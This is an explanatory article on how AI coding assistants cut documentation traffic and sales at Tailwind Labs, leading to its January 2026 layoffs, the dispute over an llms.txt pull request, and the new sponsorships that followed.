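# The Tailwind Labs layoffs of January 2026: how AI coding assistants cut the income of a popular open-source project

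## Tailwind CSS and how its free documentation sold paid products

Tailwind CSS is a free framework for styling web pages, and Tailwind Labs is the small Canadian company that maintains it. In January 2026 Adam Wathan, the framework's creator and the company's head, disclosed that he had laid off three of his four engineers, and blamed "the brutal impact AI has had on our business". Gooding reported in *Tailwind CSS Announces 75% Layoffs as LLMs Reshape OSS Business Models* (2026) that visits to the documentation had fallen about 40% since early 2023 and revenue had fallen close to 80%, although the framework was more popular than ever. In September the e-commerce company Shopify took over Tailwind Labs. Wathan promised in *Tailwind Labs is joining Shopify* that the framework would stay free, but he closed the paid products to new customers.

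A framework can gain users while its company loses most of its revenue, depending on what the company sells and where people discover those products.

### One button, styled twice

A web page is a text file in a language called HTML, which sets out what the page contains: a heading, a paragraph, a button. A second language, CSS (Cascading Style Sheets), controls how those things look. The traditional way to style a button is to make up a name for it (a "class"), write that name on the button, and then describe the class somewhere else, normally in a separate file:

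```html
<button class="save-button">Save</button>
```

```css
.save-button {
  background-color: #3b82f6;
  color: white;
  font-weight: 700;
  padding: 8px 16px;
  border-radius: 4px;
}
```

Tailwind CSS comes with a large stock of classes that already have names, each of which applies a single styling rule. These are utility classes. A developer gets the same button by stringing six of them together, as in this variant of an example from Tailwind Labs' documentation:

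```html
<button class="bg-blue-500 text-white font-bold py-2 px-4 rounded">Save</button>
```

The first class makes the background medium blue, the next two make the text white and bold, and the last rounds the corners. The "py" and "px" classes set the vertical and horizontal padding, which is the empty space around the word. Tailwind multiplies the number in every padding class by the project's spacing unit, which is 4 pixels by default, so "py-2" gives 8 pixels above and below, and "px-4" gives 16 on either side. Wathan (2022), in *I'm Adam Wathan, I created Tailwind CSS*, a question-and-answer session on the forum Indie Hackers, said he regretted that a 4 in a class name means 16 pixels and called it a "pointless abstraction". By then, too many websites relied on it for him to change it.

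The second version is uglier, as Tailwind Labs admits in its documentation ("it's kind of ugly"). In return, developers no longer have to invent names, and they can change one button without worrying about what else on the site shares its styles.

It also suits a language model, which produces code as a stream of text. To write the first version well, a model has to use the same made-up name in two places and account for the rest of the stylesheet. In the second version, all the button's styling is on the button's own line, and "px-4" means the same thing in nearly every Tailwind project in the model's training data. In *Unlocking the conversion of Web Screenshots into HTML Code*, Laurençon, Tronchon and Sanh (2024) built two million synthetic web pages to train a model that turns screenshots into code. They chose Tailwind because the styling sits inside the HTML and the code is shorter and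 easier to learn from. In *Figma2Code*, a benchmark for turning design files into web pages, Gui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add that a standard set of classes narrows the range of outputs a model has to choose from.

Those are reasons for a design choice, but the evidence is mixed. Laurençon and colleagues found that their Tailwind model sometimes made errors that an earlier model, trained on ordinary CSS, had not made. They guessed that Tailwind was still too rare in their base model's training data. The fixed names also help only if a model uses them. Tailwind accepts exact values too, such as "w-[123px]" for a width of 123 pixels, and some models used them often when Gui and colleagues gave them a design's exact measurements. About 38% of the classes GPT-5 wrote were of this kind, as were half of Grok 4's.

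By 2026 Tailwind was no longer rare. *Generative UI* (2026), a paper on models that build interfaces on request, includes a prompt that requires Tailwind in every page. In Amplifying's *Tailwind CSS*, a test of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, the agent picked Tailwind in 52 of 76 answers about styling and hand-written styles in 13. Some of those choices reflected the project's existing setup. The newest model in the test chose Tailwind every time in a project built with Next.js, a popular toolkit whose standard setup can include Tailwind, but in 27% of answers in a project built with a different toolkit.

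### Free code, and how people count it

Tailwind CSS is open source, so anyone can read its code. Its MIT license, one of the most permissive in common use, lets people copy, change and even sell the code without paying, as long as they keep the copyright notice. Tailwind's maintainers review changes and fix faults. Outsiders suggest changes by opening a pull request, a proposed edit to the project's files, which a maintainer can merge or close. Maintainers have to read all of these proposals, and in 2022 Wathan called handling the community's requests and bug reports "an enormous amount of work".

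Developers download the framework from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Tailwind Labs earned nothing directly from these downloads or from the framework's use. Every download counts as an install, including those made by automated systems each time they rebuild a website, so installs far outnumber users. In September 2026, Wathan said there were over 110 million installs a week. The 2025 State of CSS survey gives a better idea of how widely Tailwind is used. In that survey, 51% of respondents used it, according to BetaKit's *Tailwind finds “stable, long-term home” with Shopify acquisition*.

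### From leftover stylesheet to company

Tailwind began as the stylesheet for a side project, and nobody planned it as a framework or a business. In his 2020 history of the framework, Wathan traces it to a week he took off work in 2015 to build a link-sharing site called Digest. He would normally have used Bootstrap, then the dominant framework, but it had just switched to a styling language he hated, so he spent most of the week writing his own styles. Digest didn't last, but he kept copying its stylesheet into new projects. He noticed that with each move the parts describing whole components (a button, a card) got shorter and the small single-purpose classes multiplied, because only the small classes fitted a new design.

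In 2017 he was live-streaming his work on another product, KiteTail, and viewers kept asking about the CSS. He and Jonathan Reinink, a friend who was using the same styles on a very different-looking product, spent the summer making them general enough to publish. They were finishing the first release and its documentation on Halloween night.

Before Tailwind CSS made money, Wathan lived off programming books and courses. In December 2018 he and the designer Steve Schoger released *Refactoring UI*, a book on interface design for developers, and its sales allowed him to work full-time on Tailwind CSS from January 2019. Version 1.0 came out in May, and the two men spent the rest of the year trying and discarding business ideas. They settled on Tailwind UI, which went on sale in February 2020 and took in nearly $2 million in about five months.

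They hired almost at once because two people could not look after both the product and the framework. They settled on the name Tailwind Labs around the time Wathan published *Simon Vrachliotis Joins Tailwind Labs*, a post welcoming one of the first recruits. The team had seven people by September 2022. In 2026, Wathan told the business podcast Startups for the Rest of Us that it had eight at its largest.

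### What was for sale

Tailwind CSS deliberately supplies only utility classes, without the finished buttons and menus that Bootstrap includes, and developers without design skills can combine those classes badly. Tailwind Plus, originally called Tailwind UI, sells finished combinations: more than 500 components to copy and adapt, a dozen full website templates, and a starter kit for applications built with React, a widely used interface library. Tailwind Labs charged $299 for an individual and $979 for a team of up to 25. Both were one-time licenses that covered any number of projects and included everything the company added later.

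*Refactoring UI* stayed on sale alongside it. The full package, a 218-page ebook with three video tutorials, had a regular price of $149, according to Tailwind Labs. By September 2022, the book had brought in over $2.5 million.

Sponsorship was the remaining source of income, and for years Wathan was reluctant to pursue it. In 2022 he said he turned down every partnership proposal, though many would probably have made money. He told Startups for the Rest of Us that he had taken "an irrational amount of pride" in paying for open-source work with a real product and hated the thought of living on donations. The company eventually set up a partner program, in which businesses pay a recurring fee for exposure on the website and quicker attention to their bug reports, but it struggled to sign up partners before January 2026.

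### The documentation funnel

That left the company relying mostly on Tailwind Plus, which it sold through an unusual channel, the free framework's documentation. The framework has far too many utility classes to memorize, so developers regularly look them up there. Those pages link to the paid products. Most readers ignore the links, but occasionally one with a deadline and no designer decides that saving a week's work is worth $299 and buys one.

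Wathan understood early on that customers came from the documentation. In 2022 he described it as some of the company's most important marketing and expected work on it to be far more effective than a Facebook advertisement. In a January 2026 podcast episode that Gooding quotes, he said of the documentation, "That's our entire distribution." In Pragmatic AI's *AI's Impact on Open Source Funding*, he called it more or less the only place where the company could show its commercial products.

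Tailwind Labs had not always depended so heavily on its documentation to sell paid products. When Wathan explained in 2022 why Tailwind UI had stood out from its many rivals, he credited first of all the trust that he and Schoger had built before the book came out, when they would sometimes spend two weeks on a single tweet. In the same session he admitted that he had been tweeting less and had neglected the videos and the newsletter, and that the company was "coasting". The company seems to have come to depend on its documentation partly because it was doing less of this other marketing.

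As a formula, the funnel is:

**revenue = visits × share of visitors who buy × price**

In a hypothetical example, a site gets a million visits a month and one visit in 2,000 ends in a $299 sale, so it earns $149,500 a month. If visits fall 40%, to 600,000, and nothing else changes, revenue also falls 40%, to $89,700. If revenue falls by a larger percentage than visits, then the share of visits that end in a sale or the average price paid must also have fallen. The list price explains little of such a drop at Tailwind Labs, at least for teams, because the company was already charging them $979 under the old product name at the end of 2024.

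Installs are not in the formula. They mattered only because people who installed the framework used to read its documentation, and a developer who gets the class name from an AI coding assistant does not need to open the page.

### Why customers paid only once

One-time licenses can lower the middle term, the share of visitors who buy. Someone who bought in 2021 may read the documentation every working day for years, and none of those visits can produce another sale. A single team license removes up to 25 potential buyers. In the invented example, the company needs 500 new customers every month to keep its revenue steady. If only 250 buy, that month's revenue halves, however many customers bought before. A subscription business would still be collecting from its earlier customers.

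Wathan knew this. A participant in the 2022 session had asked him whether there was really a never-ending supply of new developers, and he discussed the issue in 2023 on Hackers Incorporated, a podcast he hosted with the software founder Ben Orenstein. The episode argued for lifetime pricing and included a segment titled "What about when you run out of new customers?"

After the layoffs, he explained again on Startups for the Rest of Us why he had accepted the risk. Customers can copy a library of templates in an afternoon, whereas they use accounting software every week, so he expected subscribers to download everything, cancel, and come back for a month when there was something new. He also believed that far more people bought when there was no subscription to put them off. He conceded that an annual plan might have worked, and thought in hindsight that teams could have paid by subscription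 from the start.

Sales seemed to support his view at the time. Until the summer of 2022 Tailwind UI came in separate packages, so an existing customer could still buy the next one. Then the company moved to a single payment for everything, present and future, and by the time of the 2023 episode the business had doubled. It is hard to say how much of that growth came from the pricing, because the company launched its website templates the same summer and the framework was still gaining users. The change also left the company with little more to sell to existing customers.

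His last reason was that he did not expect Tailwind CSS to stay popular. Web developers change tools often, and he wanted to "capitalize on the moment" and put away as much profit as possible in case it all went away. The plan worked financially. He has said that the founders did very well and that the staff probably earned more than they would have elsewhere. But Tailwind Labs had paid out its profits as it earned them and had never raised money from investors, so it depended on current sales to pay its engineers.

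## 2023 to 2025: installs rose while documentation visits and sales fell

Tailwind Labs' revenue peaked in early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and then fell steadily for three years. Wathan told Pragmatic AI that AI had cut sales through "two problems that kind of stack on top of each other". Developers who would once have looked something up in the documentation now asked an AI coding assistant, so fewer of them came across Tailwind Plus. Assistants could also produce the kind of components that Tailwind Plus sold, so people who did know about it had less reason to pay.

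In the funnel formula, the number of visits falls when developers ask an assistant, and the share of visitors who buy falls when developers use one to generate components. These effects multiply, so a company that keeps 60% of its visits and sells half as often per visit keeps 30% of its sales.

### One pricing table, in 2022 and in 2025

Suppose that in late 2022 a developer at a small software company has to build a pricing page that shows three plans side by side, with the middle one highlighted, and stacks them in one column on a phone. She knows Tailwind CSS fairly well but can't remember how to make three equal columns. She finds "grid-cols-3" in the documentation, then goes back for the prefix that applies a class only on wider screens, and again for borders and shadows. Those pages link to Tailwind UI, since renamed Tailwind Plus. Her page works but looks amateurish, so she follows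 the link, finds a finished pricing section, and asks her boss for $299 to buy Tailwind UI.

In 2025 she types a request for the same page into the coding agent in her editor. A minute later she has a file with this line near the top:

```html
<div class="grid gap-8 md:grid-cols-3">
```

She had to look up the "md:" prefix in 2022. Now she asks the agent if she wonders what it does, and she never opens the documentation, so Tailwind Labs loses a reader. Even if a colleague tells her about Tailwind Plus, she probably won't pay $299 for the collection because she already has a decent table. The agent's table may well be worse than the one for sale, but it only has to be good enough for her deadline.

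Wathan works this way himself. While building a template, he needed a drawing of a rising graph that would scale properly in a browser. He pasted a screenshot into v0, an AI tool that generates interfaces, and got a small app with sliders for adjusting the graph. He never expected to use the app again. But he thought the result of a single prompt was often not good enough to release as a finished product, and he had not yet found a way to build interfaces with AI that felt right to him.

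The two losses probably did not start together. In early 2023 a chatbot could already tell a developer which class makes three columns, but assistants took longer to become good at building a whole page inside an existing project. Wathan recalled that mid-2024 was still the era of "tab completion", when assistants mostly finished the line a developer was typing. He had asked on Twitter for a tool that could repeat an edit across a whole project, and nobody could name one. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) compares scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from GitHub projects. Anthropic's Claude 2 solved 1.96% of the tasks in results published in 2024, and by early 2026 Claude 4.5 solved 74.2%. Generated components are therefore a weak explanation for the first year or so of falling revenue, and a better one for 2025.

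### Why the assistant chose Tailwind

Developers starting a new project could get Tailwind CSS without asking for it. Developers often don't specify which libraries (packages of ready-made code) to use, as *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) points out, and the model then chooses for them.

In *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack*, Ong attributes the choice mainly to training data. In its standing instructions, Anthropic tells its agent Claude Code to follow a project's existing conventions, without naming a framework in that passage. An empty project has no conventions, so the agent defaults to whatever was most common in its training code. When a request was reworded, the agent chose the same tool about 76% of the time.

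Tailwind CSS was already popular when the assistants picked it up from that training data. According to Tailwind Weekly's *Tailwind CSS is now the most popular CSS framework on NPM*, the framework overtook Bootstrap in downloads in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT.

AI companies also steer people toward Tailwind. OpenAI's *GPT-5 for Coding*, a tip sheet, includes sample instructions that make Tailwind the default for styling. The Decoder's *OpenAI publishes a prompting playbook that helps designers get better frontend results* reports that OpenAI recommended Tailwind together with React for the later GPT-5.4. Vale.Rocks' *AI is Stifling Tech Adoption* cites leaked instructions for Claude's "artifacts" feature, which displays a working page beside the chat. Those instructions mention both React and Tailwind.

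Vale.Rocks also ran a test in February 2025, asking four chatbots three times each for a web app of any kind. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ChatGPT 4o used React with Tailwind every time. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 never used Tailwind. Twelve answers don't prove much, but they suggest that the use of Tailwind varied a lot between chatbots.

A year later came a much larger test, though of only one agent. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, gave Claude Code 2,430 requests in four new projects without naming any tool. This is the test in which Tailwind won 52 of 76 styling answers. Amplifying, the firm behind it, gives each model's share in the two projects where styling came up:

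| Model | Next.js project | Vite project |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 91% | 33% |
| Opus 4.5 | 87% | 67% |
| Opus 4.6 | 100% | 27% |

Vite is a more general toolkit and, unlike Next.js, does not offer Tailwind in its standard setup. With Vite, two of the three models usually chose something else. Nearly all the answers without Tailwind used hand-written CSS or CSS Modules, which keep each component's styles separate. Each percentage in the table is based on at most fifteen answers, so the differences between models may be noise, but the gap between the projects is too large to be noise.

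When Ong and Vikati asked for interface components in the same test, Claude Code picked shadcn/ui, a free collection that uses Tailwind classes, in 64 of 71 answers. This result is worse for Tailwind Labs because an agent can favor the framework without ever sending anyone to the company's paid products.

These numbers call for caution. Amplifying sells this kind of benchmark to companies that make developer tools, and it used Claude Code to classify Claude Code's own answers. Many of the prompts also asked what the developer should use, and *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* found that models' recommendations poorly predict what they use in their code.

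Coding agents seldom choose a framework in established projects. Twist and Zhang (2026), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 pull requests by coding agents and found that only 1.3% added a new library to the project. In JavaScript and TypeScript, the languages of most Tailwind projects, 9 out of 7,480 did. Any boost that agents give to Tailwind CSS must therefore come mostly from new projects. Tailwind's absence from the study's lists of most-used libraries means little, because Twist and Zhang counted imports in program files and developers usually load Tailwind through a stylesheet.

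Ong suggests that the preference reinforces itself because agents recommend a popular tool, developers build more projects with it, and those projects become training data for the next models. This is plausible, but Ong acknowledges not having measured the whole loop.

### What the install counts show

npm publishes a weekly download count for every package, and several other sites repeat it. They include two security companies, Socket and Snyk, and an open index of software packages, which gives monthly totals in Ecosyste.ms' *Package Usage*. Archived copies of these pages, together with npm's own page and figures from Tailwind Weekly and Wathan, give the following series for Tailwind CSS.

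| Date | Installs per week | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 4.5 million | Tailwind Weekly |
| April 2024 | about 6 million (25.5 million a month) | Ecosyste.ms |
| September 2024 | 10.0 million | Socket |
| December 2024 | 11.4 million | Snyk |
| April 2025 | 15.9 million | Snyk |
| July 2025 | 15.8 million | npm |
| December 24, 2025 | 23.3 million | Socket |
| January 6, 2026 | 19.6 million | Socket |
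| About March 2026 | about 44 million (190.5 million a month) | Ecosyste.ms |
| April 1, 2026 | 75.2 million | Socket |
| April 30, 2026 | 69.2 million | Socket |
| July 2, 2026 | 97.0 million | Socket |
| September 8, 2026 | 91.5 million | Socket |
| September 9, 2026 | over 110 million | Wathan |

Most of the dates are when the copies were archived, so the counts may be somewhat older, particularly the one for April 2024. Wathan's figure is about a fifth higher than the one on Socket's page a day earlier, and he did not say which week he meant.

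Reports in January 2026 put installs at about 75 million a month, or roughly 17 million a week. Wathan put them at 110 million a week in September, so installs had grown more than sixfold in eight months.

Installs rose about fivefold in the three years to December 2025, then more than tripled in the next fourteen weeks. Growth on that scale is hard to explain by people adopting the framework. Tailwind Weekly's *1 Billion Downloads* marked the framework's first billion downloads in December 2024, after seven years. At the rate on Socket's page in September 2026, another billion downloads takes eleven weeks.

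Because automated builds count, a small team can cause a great many installs. If five developers together make 40 changes to their project in a week, and their build service runs three jobs on every change, each on a blank machine, they generate 120 installs. If the service saves its packages between jobs, they may generate almost none. Coding agents can add more. OpenAI's agent Codex, for example, runs in a cloud workspace, and an agent that starts each task in a fresh workspace may have to download the project's packages every time. Such downloads could account for much of the jump in 2026, but nobody can tell how much from npm's count, which does not separate people from machines.

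The count also varies with the working calendar. It fell 16% between Christmas Eve and January 6, and it's unlikely that a sixth of Tailwind's users stopped using it in that time. Some use isn't counted at all. The prompt in *Generative UI* makes the model load Tailwind directly from a web address, so pages built that way don't add to npm installs.

Stars on GitHub, which hosts the project's code, are a crude measure of human interest. They work like public bookmarks, and each account can star a project only once. Tailwind CSS had about 83,900 stars in December 2024, according to Snyk's page, and about 94,100 by around March 2026, according to Ecosyste.ms. Stars rose 12% while weekly installs roughly quadrupled. The number of users may have grown faster than stars, since long-standing users who had already starred the project could not do so again, but the comparison is another reason not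 to treat installs as a count of people.

### Visits per unit of use

Wathan's figure of a 40% fall means that the documentation had 0.6 times as many visits as in early 2023. If use of the framework tripled over the same period, then visits per unit of use were

**0.6 / 3 = 0.2**

of their earlier level, a fall of 80%. The tripling is an assumption. Wathan's own phrase was that Tailwind was "more popular than ever", and installs grew more than that, by a factor of between 4.4 and 5.2 from November 2022 to the turn of 2026. On those numbers the fall is 86% to 88%. But machines account for some of the extra installs, and machines were never going to buy templates. At the other extreme, if the number of people using Tailwind CSS did not grow at all, each of them still visited 40% less. So the range is wide, and 80% is a reasonable figure toward its upper end.

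It matches the fall in revenue only by coincidence, because use of the framework is not part of the funnel formula.

### The same pattern on Stack Overflow

Tailwind Labs' traffic figures come only from Wathan, but there is public evidence that developers were asking AI assistants instead of looking for answers elsewhere. Much of it concerns Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Koren and colleagues plotted weekly installs of Tailwind CSS against new Stack Overflow questions tagged Tailwind, with each set to 100 at its March 2025 average, and showed that installs rose while questions fell.

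The chart fits Wathan's account but is weak evidence on its own. Koren and colleagues also show that questions fell across all of Stack Overflow, so the decline was not specific to Tailwind. Users of an older framework post fewer new questions because the common ones already have answers. Questions may also be a poor guide to documentation visits, because people usually post when they are stuck but mostly visit Tailwind's documentation to quickly check a class name.

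A 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, which Koren and colleagues summarize, provides better evidence that AI caused the wider decline. It compared Stack Overflow with similar sites whose users had limited access to ChatGPT. This comparison controls for anything that reduced questions on all of the sites, such as a quiet year for programming. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to the other sites.

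That result covers only the first half of 2023 and models that are now very old, but Tailwind Labs' revenue also began to fall in that period. It shows that developers could change where they looked for help quickly enough to fit the timing of that fall. Stack Overflow's traffic has kept dropping sharply since. In early 2026 Wathan mentioned a widely shared chart that, as he remembered it, showed traffic back at its launch-day level.

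Wathan saw the same thing happening to people who teach programming. He said Laracasts, which sells video lessons on the web framework Laravel, was struggling to interest developers in new features because they were typing less of the code themselves, which he was also trying to do.

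## November 2025 to January 2026: the forecast, the layoffs and the refused pull request

On November 18, 2025, a developer with the username quantizor opened pull request #2388 on the code for the Tailwind CSS website. It would have published a plain-text copy of all the framework's documentation for AI coding assistants to read. Wathan did not act on the proposal for seven weeks. He closed it in early January, after laying off three engineers, and the layoffs became public through his comments on the pull request.

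### What llms.txt is

A language model given documentation as an ordinary web page has to process the page's menus, scripts and styling along with the text. This adds to the cost, because AI services usually charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Cloudflare, which runs a large network of servers for websites, counted 15,229 tokens in one of its own tutorials as a web page and 2,110 in Markdown, a plain-text format that marks headings and links with a few symbols.

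The llms.txt convention gives models the cheaper version. Jeremy Howard of the AI research group fast.ai proposed it in September 2024, as xeland314 notes in *Web Standards 2026*. A site's owner publishes a Markdown file called llms.txt with the site's name, a short summary and lists of links, in the layout that specification.website's *llms.txt* sets out. For an invented framework, it might begin like this:

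```
# Example Framework
> A free framework for styling web pages.

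## Docs
- [Padding](/docs/padding.md): Classes for the space inside an element.
```

This kind of file is only an index, and some sites put the full text in a second file. The developer drawing toolkit tldraw has both an llms.txt with links and an llms-full.txt with the articles, according to its *LLM documentation*. Quantizor's proposed file was called llms.txt but was closer to an llms-full.txt. It combined the text of every documentation page, according to kevlened's summary, *GitHub Pull Request Proposes LLM-Optimized Documentation Endpoint for Tailwind CSS*.

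Wathan told Pragmatic AI that many users had asked for something like this so they could paste the documentation into a chatbot or have an agent fetch it. He ignored the pull request because he was already worried about falling visits and did not want to make it easier to skip the site. He remembered the pull request being open for "like six months", but it had been open for seven weeks.

### The holiday forecast

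Three days after quantizor opened the pull request, Wathan released an episode of his solo podcast, *Adam's Morning Walk*, titled "The Tailwind business ain't what it used to be". Its summary reads, "Revenue is way down, and my best ideas for turning it around haven't worked." So he knew in November that sales were poor, but he had not yet worked out that they were still falling.

He said on Startups for the Rest of Us that he missed the decline because it was so gradual that every month felt like the bottom. The company could still pay its bills, and he spent his days on the products and seldom looked at spreadsheets. Over the Christmas holidays he plotted the trend and found that revenue was dropping by about $15,000 a month. If that continued, expenses would exceed revenue in "six or seven" months.

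He gave neither the company's monthly revenue nor its costs, but his two numbers imply the gap between them. If a gap closes by $15,000 a month and takes six months to disappear, it starts at

**6 × $15,000 = $90,000 a month**

This figure is an inference from round numbers, and using seven months would make it $105,000. It suggests that Tailwind Labs was still taking in more than it spent when Wathan laid people off.

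The layoffs changed the forecast less than one might expect. Tailwind Labs had advertised engineering jobs at $250,000 to $300,000 a year in total compensation, according to PPC Land, a news site about online advertising. At the lower figure, the three engineers would have earned a combined $62,500 a month. The table shows the monthly surplus with and without their pay, excluding severance and assuming that revenue keeps falling at the same rate.

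| Months after the forecast | With four engineers | With one engineer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $90,000 | $152,500 |
| 2 | $60,000 | $122,500 |
| 4 | $30,000 | $92,500 |
| 6 | $0 | $62,500 |
| 8 | –$30,000 | $32,500 |
| 10 | –$60,000 | $2,500 |

By these estimates, the layoffs gave the company about four more months. Wathan seems to have viewed them similarly, telling Pragmatic AI that the smaller company would be in a good place as long as some of its new projects began to turn things around.

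He cut costs while he could still pay the engineers well to leave. He was most afraid of having to tell them one day that there was no money for their jobs or for severance. Three months' severance for three people each earning $250,000 a year, for example, is $187,500, or about two months of the January surplus. By July there would have been no surplus to pay it from. He could have waited, since the surplus in the middle column adds up to more than $250,000 before it reaches zero, but he had already spent two years trying to reverse the decline and could not control whether the next attempt worked.

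The founders had made a good deal of money from the business and could also have used their savings to keep the engineers on. Wathan rejected this idea on Startups for the Rest of Us, saying it would mean investing in a business that didn't work and keeping people in jobs they ought to be leaving. He also ruled out loans when he spoke to Pragmatic AI.

### Was revenue down 70% or 80%?

Wathan wrote in January that revenue was down "close to 80%". Rob Walling, the host of Startups for the Rest of Us, later recalled the figure as "maybe 70%", and Wathan did not correct him. A 70% drop would leave the company with 50% more revenue than an 80% drop.

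Wathan's own written figure of an 80% fall is the better evidence, but it doesn't fit a steady loss of $15,000 a month. At that rate, monthly revenue would have fallen by $525,000 over the roughly 35 months from early 2023 to the end of 2025. If that was 80% of the peak, about $131,000 a month remained. Subtracting the $90,000 surplus leaves only $41,000 for all costs, but four engineers on the advertised pay cost at least $83,000. A 70% fall would leave $225,000 in revenue and $135,000 for costs, which is believable for a company of that size.

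So either the 80% figure is a little high, or revenue fell faster at first and the decline had slowed to $15,000 a month by the time Wathan looked. A slowing decline would help explain why he kept thinking revenue had stopped falling.

### Who lost their jobs

Wathan laid off three of Tailwind Labs' four engineers. The 75% in his announcement referred to the engineering team, but some reports applied it to the whole company, including Neowin's *Tailwind lays off 75% employees as AI kills majority of its revenue*.

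Three owners, one engineer and a part-time employee remained, according to The Decoder's *Tailwind's shattered business model is a grim warning for every business*. PPC Land leaves out the part-time employee, but Wathan later told Pragmatic AI that the company had about five people. With the three who left, that makes eight, which matches his complaint on his podcast that he couldn't find a way to pay "eight people" to work on such a popular framework. The company therefore lost three of its eight people, or 38%.

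PPC Land quotes Wathan as saying he used a percentage because "just saying '3 people' undersold the impact". He had a point, since the cut was large for a team that maintains software used by millions. But Wathan also writes code for the framework, so Tailwind CSS lost less than three-quarters of the people working on it.

The layoffs probably happened on January 6. Wathan made them public in a comment saying the engineers had lost their jobs "yesterday", and Weichart, who reproduced the comment on his website, dates it January 7. But GitHub shows dates in each reader's time zone, so a comment written in Canada late on January 6 can appear under January 7 in Europe. If that happened here, the layoffs were on January 5. Time zones may also explain why PPC Land dates the pull request November 19, a day later than Gooding does.

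### January 6 to 8: the comments, the podcast and the locked thread

According to the blogger Sebin in *Tailwind*, quantizor tagged Tailwind Labs employees to ask for a review of the open pull request but got no reply. Other users began to ask why nobody had merged it. One comment particularly annoyed Wathan, who called it rude and entitled. His accounts differ on whether it came on the day of the layoffs or the day after.

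His first reply did not mention the layoffs. He said he had to work out how to make the business sustainable and had no time for "things that don't help us pay the bills right now". He closed the pull request but wrote, "We may add this one day".

Several people objected, and on January 7 Wathan answered them in a much longer comment, which described the layoffs and gave the figures for visits and revenue. He wrote that any time he spent on free features took away from getting the remaining staff paid. He warned that if he could not fix the company's finances, nobody would be left to maintain Tailwind CSS and it would become "unmaintained abandonware".

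The same day he released a 33-minute episode of his podcast, "We had six months left". He said that Tailwind CSS was about three times as popular as when visits to the documentation peaked. The calculation of an 80% fall in visits per unit of use assumes the same growth, but Gooding does not report how popularity was measured. He was openly upset and said he felt like an idiot for building something so widely used that could not support its team. He spent the last few minutes recommending the three engineers to other employers, describing what each was good at and offering references.

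Wathan did not intend either statement as a public announcement. He was "just venting" on the podcast, which had few listeners at the time, he told Startups for the Rest of Us. But the programmer Willison (2026) quoted the GitHub comment on his blog the same day, and a discussion on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, had 635 comments by January 8. Companies that had ignored Wathan's requests for sponsorship soon offered money.

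The pull request drew hundreds of comments before the thread was locked on January 8. PPC Land says administrators locked it and Neowin says Wathan did. Both may be right, since he runs the project. The Decoder reports that he briefly made the repository private and later admitted that he had overreacted under financial strain, which the other accounts don't mention. In a last note, Wathan thanked people for their support and wrote, "We'll figure it out I'm sure."

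### The case for and against the file

Wathan agreed that the text version would be useful but objected that it would further reduce visits to the documentation. According to The Decoder, the proposed files did not mention the company's paid products. Quantizor could easily have added a line about Tailwind Plus, but usually only an AI agent would have read it, not a potential customer.

Quantizor argued that the file would complement the website, not replace it. Another user, mtsears4, complained that closing the request sent users the message "that getting money from them is more important than providing a service". Kevlened quoted a commenter who argued that anyone who wants to earn money from software should make it as easy to use as possible, because more people will then find that it fits the way they work.

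That is good advice for a company like Cloudflare. When an agent reads Cloudflare's documentation and writes a program that runs on its servers, Cloudflare can charge for running it. Tailwind Labs earned nothing when an agent wrote "px-4". Wathan told mtsears4 that there was "just no correlation" between making Tailwind CSS easier to use and paying for its development. Three years of rising installs and falling sales support his claim. Wider use might have helped the company attract sponsors, but it had struggled to find any up to then.

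Gooding contrasts Tailwind with Nuxt, a toolkit for building websites. Nuxt's team published llms.txt files and gave away a component collection it used to sell. But the hosting company Vercel had recently acquired Nuxt, so the team no longer needed its documentation to bring in customers.

Wathan had less reason to expect that the file would prevent many visits. Gooding calls it "largely symbolic" because language models had already been trained on the public documentation. The file would still have had some practical use. xeland314 describes llms.txt as designed for use while a model is answering as well as for training, so an agent could have looked up a class newer than its training data. But an agent with web access could already open the ordinary page, though this would use more tokens. According to specification.website, the first version of the convention also left agents to guess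 that a site had such a file.

The file could have reduced visits, mainly from developers who still opened the documentation to copy a page into a chatbot or check something their assistant had got wrong. Wathan did not estimate how many of these visits there were. Losing some of them would have hurt the company, but probably not much compared with the 40% of visits it had already lost.

His other reason was the work involved. Someone had to review the change, add it to the site and maintain it, and he now had one engineer. He told Pragmatic AI that he couldn't justify spending that time on a feature he expected to make the company's position worse.

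The angriest exchange was about a different file, AGENTS.md, which Tailwind Labs offered to its sponsors. Files with this name commonly contain standing instructions that a coding agent reads before it works on a project. A user, PaulRBerg, asked whether the company was really selling AI-friendly documentation through its sponsorship program. Wathan replied that the file was short, contained his own opinions about best practice and was "not the docs at all". He resented the suggestion that he was hiding his "true intentions".

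The accusation of a hidden motive was odd, because Wathan had given money as his reason from his first reply. By his description, the two files also had little in common, since one held advice and the other would have held all the reference documentation. But PaulRBerg had correctly noticed that Tailwind Labs was already offering paying sponsors help with AI-written Tailwind code while declining to publish a free aid for the same purpose. In his long comment, Wathan said he still wanted to find a way to offer documentation for language models, but was "nervous" about doing so before he had fixed the business.

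## January 2026: sponsors and developers respond

As the argument over llms.txt wound down on January 8, companies began announcing on X that they would sponsor Tailwind CSS.

### Who offered money

Guillermo Rauch, the head of Vercel, wrote that his company's sponsorship was "a given" and called Tailwind CSS "foundational web infrastructure". PPC Land collected this and several other announcements from the same day. Logan Kilpatrick said Tailwind's new sponsors included his team at Google AI Studio, a tool that builds apps from a written prompt. Anton Osika, who runs Lovable, another app generator, gave the most direct reason: "Every app built on Lovable uses Tailwind, and we owe them a lot." Gumroad, a site for selling digital goods, and the software company Profound said they had become Partners, the most expensive of three sponsorship levels. The head of Macroscope called himself "a small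 supporter".

BestHub's *Google Steps In* also lists the database companies Neon and Supabase as sponsors, along with a joint sponsorship from Syntax and Sentry. BestHub is a weak source and seems to present a paraphrase of Wathan as a quotation, but Tailwind Labs later published a partner profile of Supabase.

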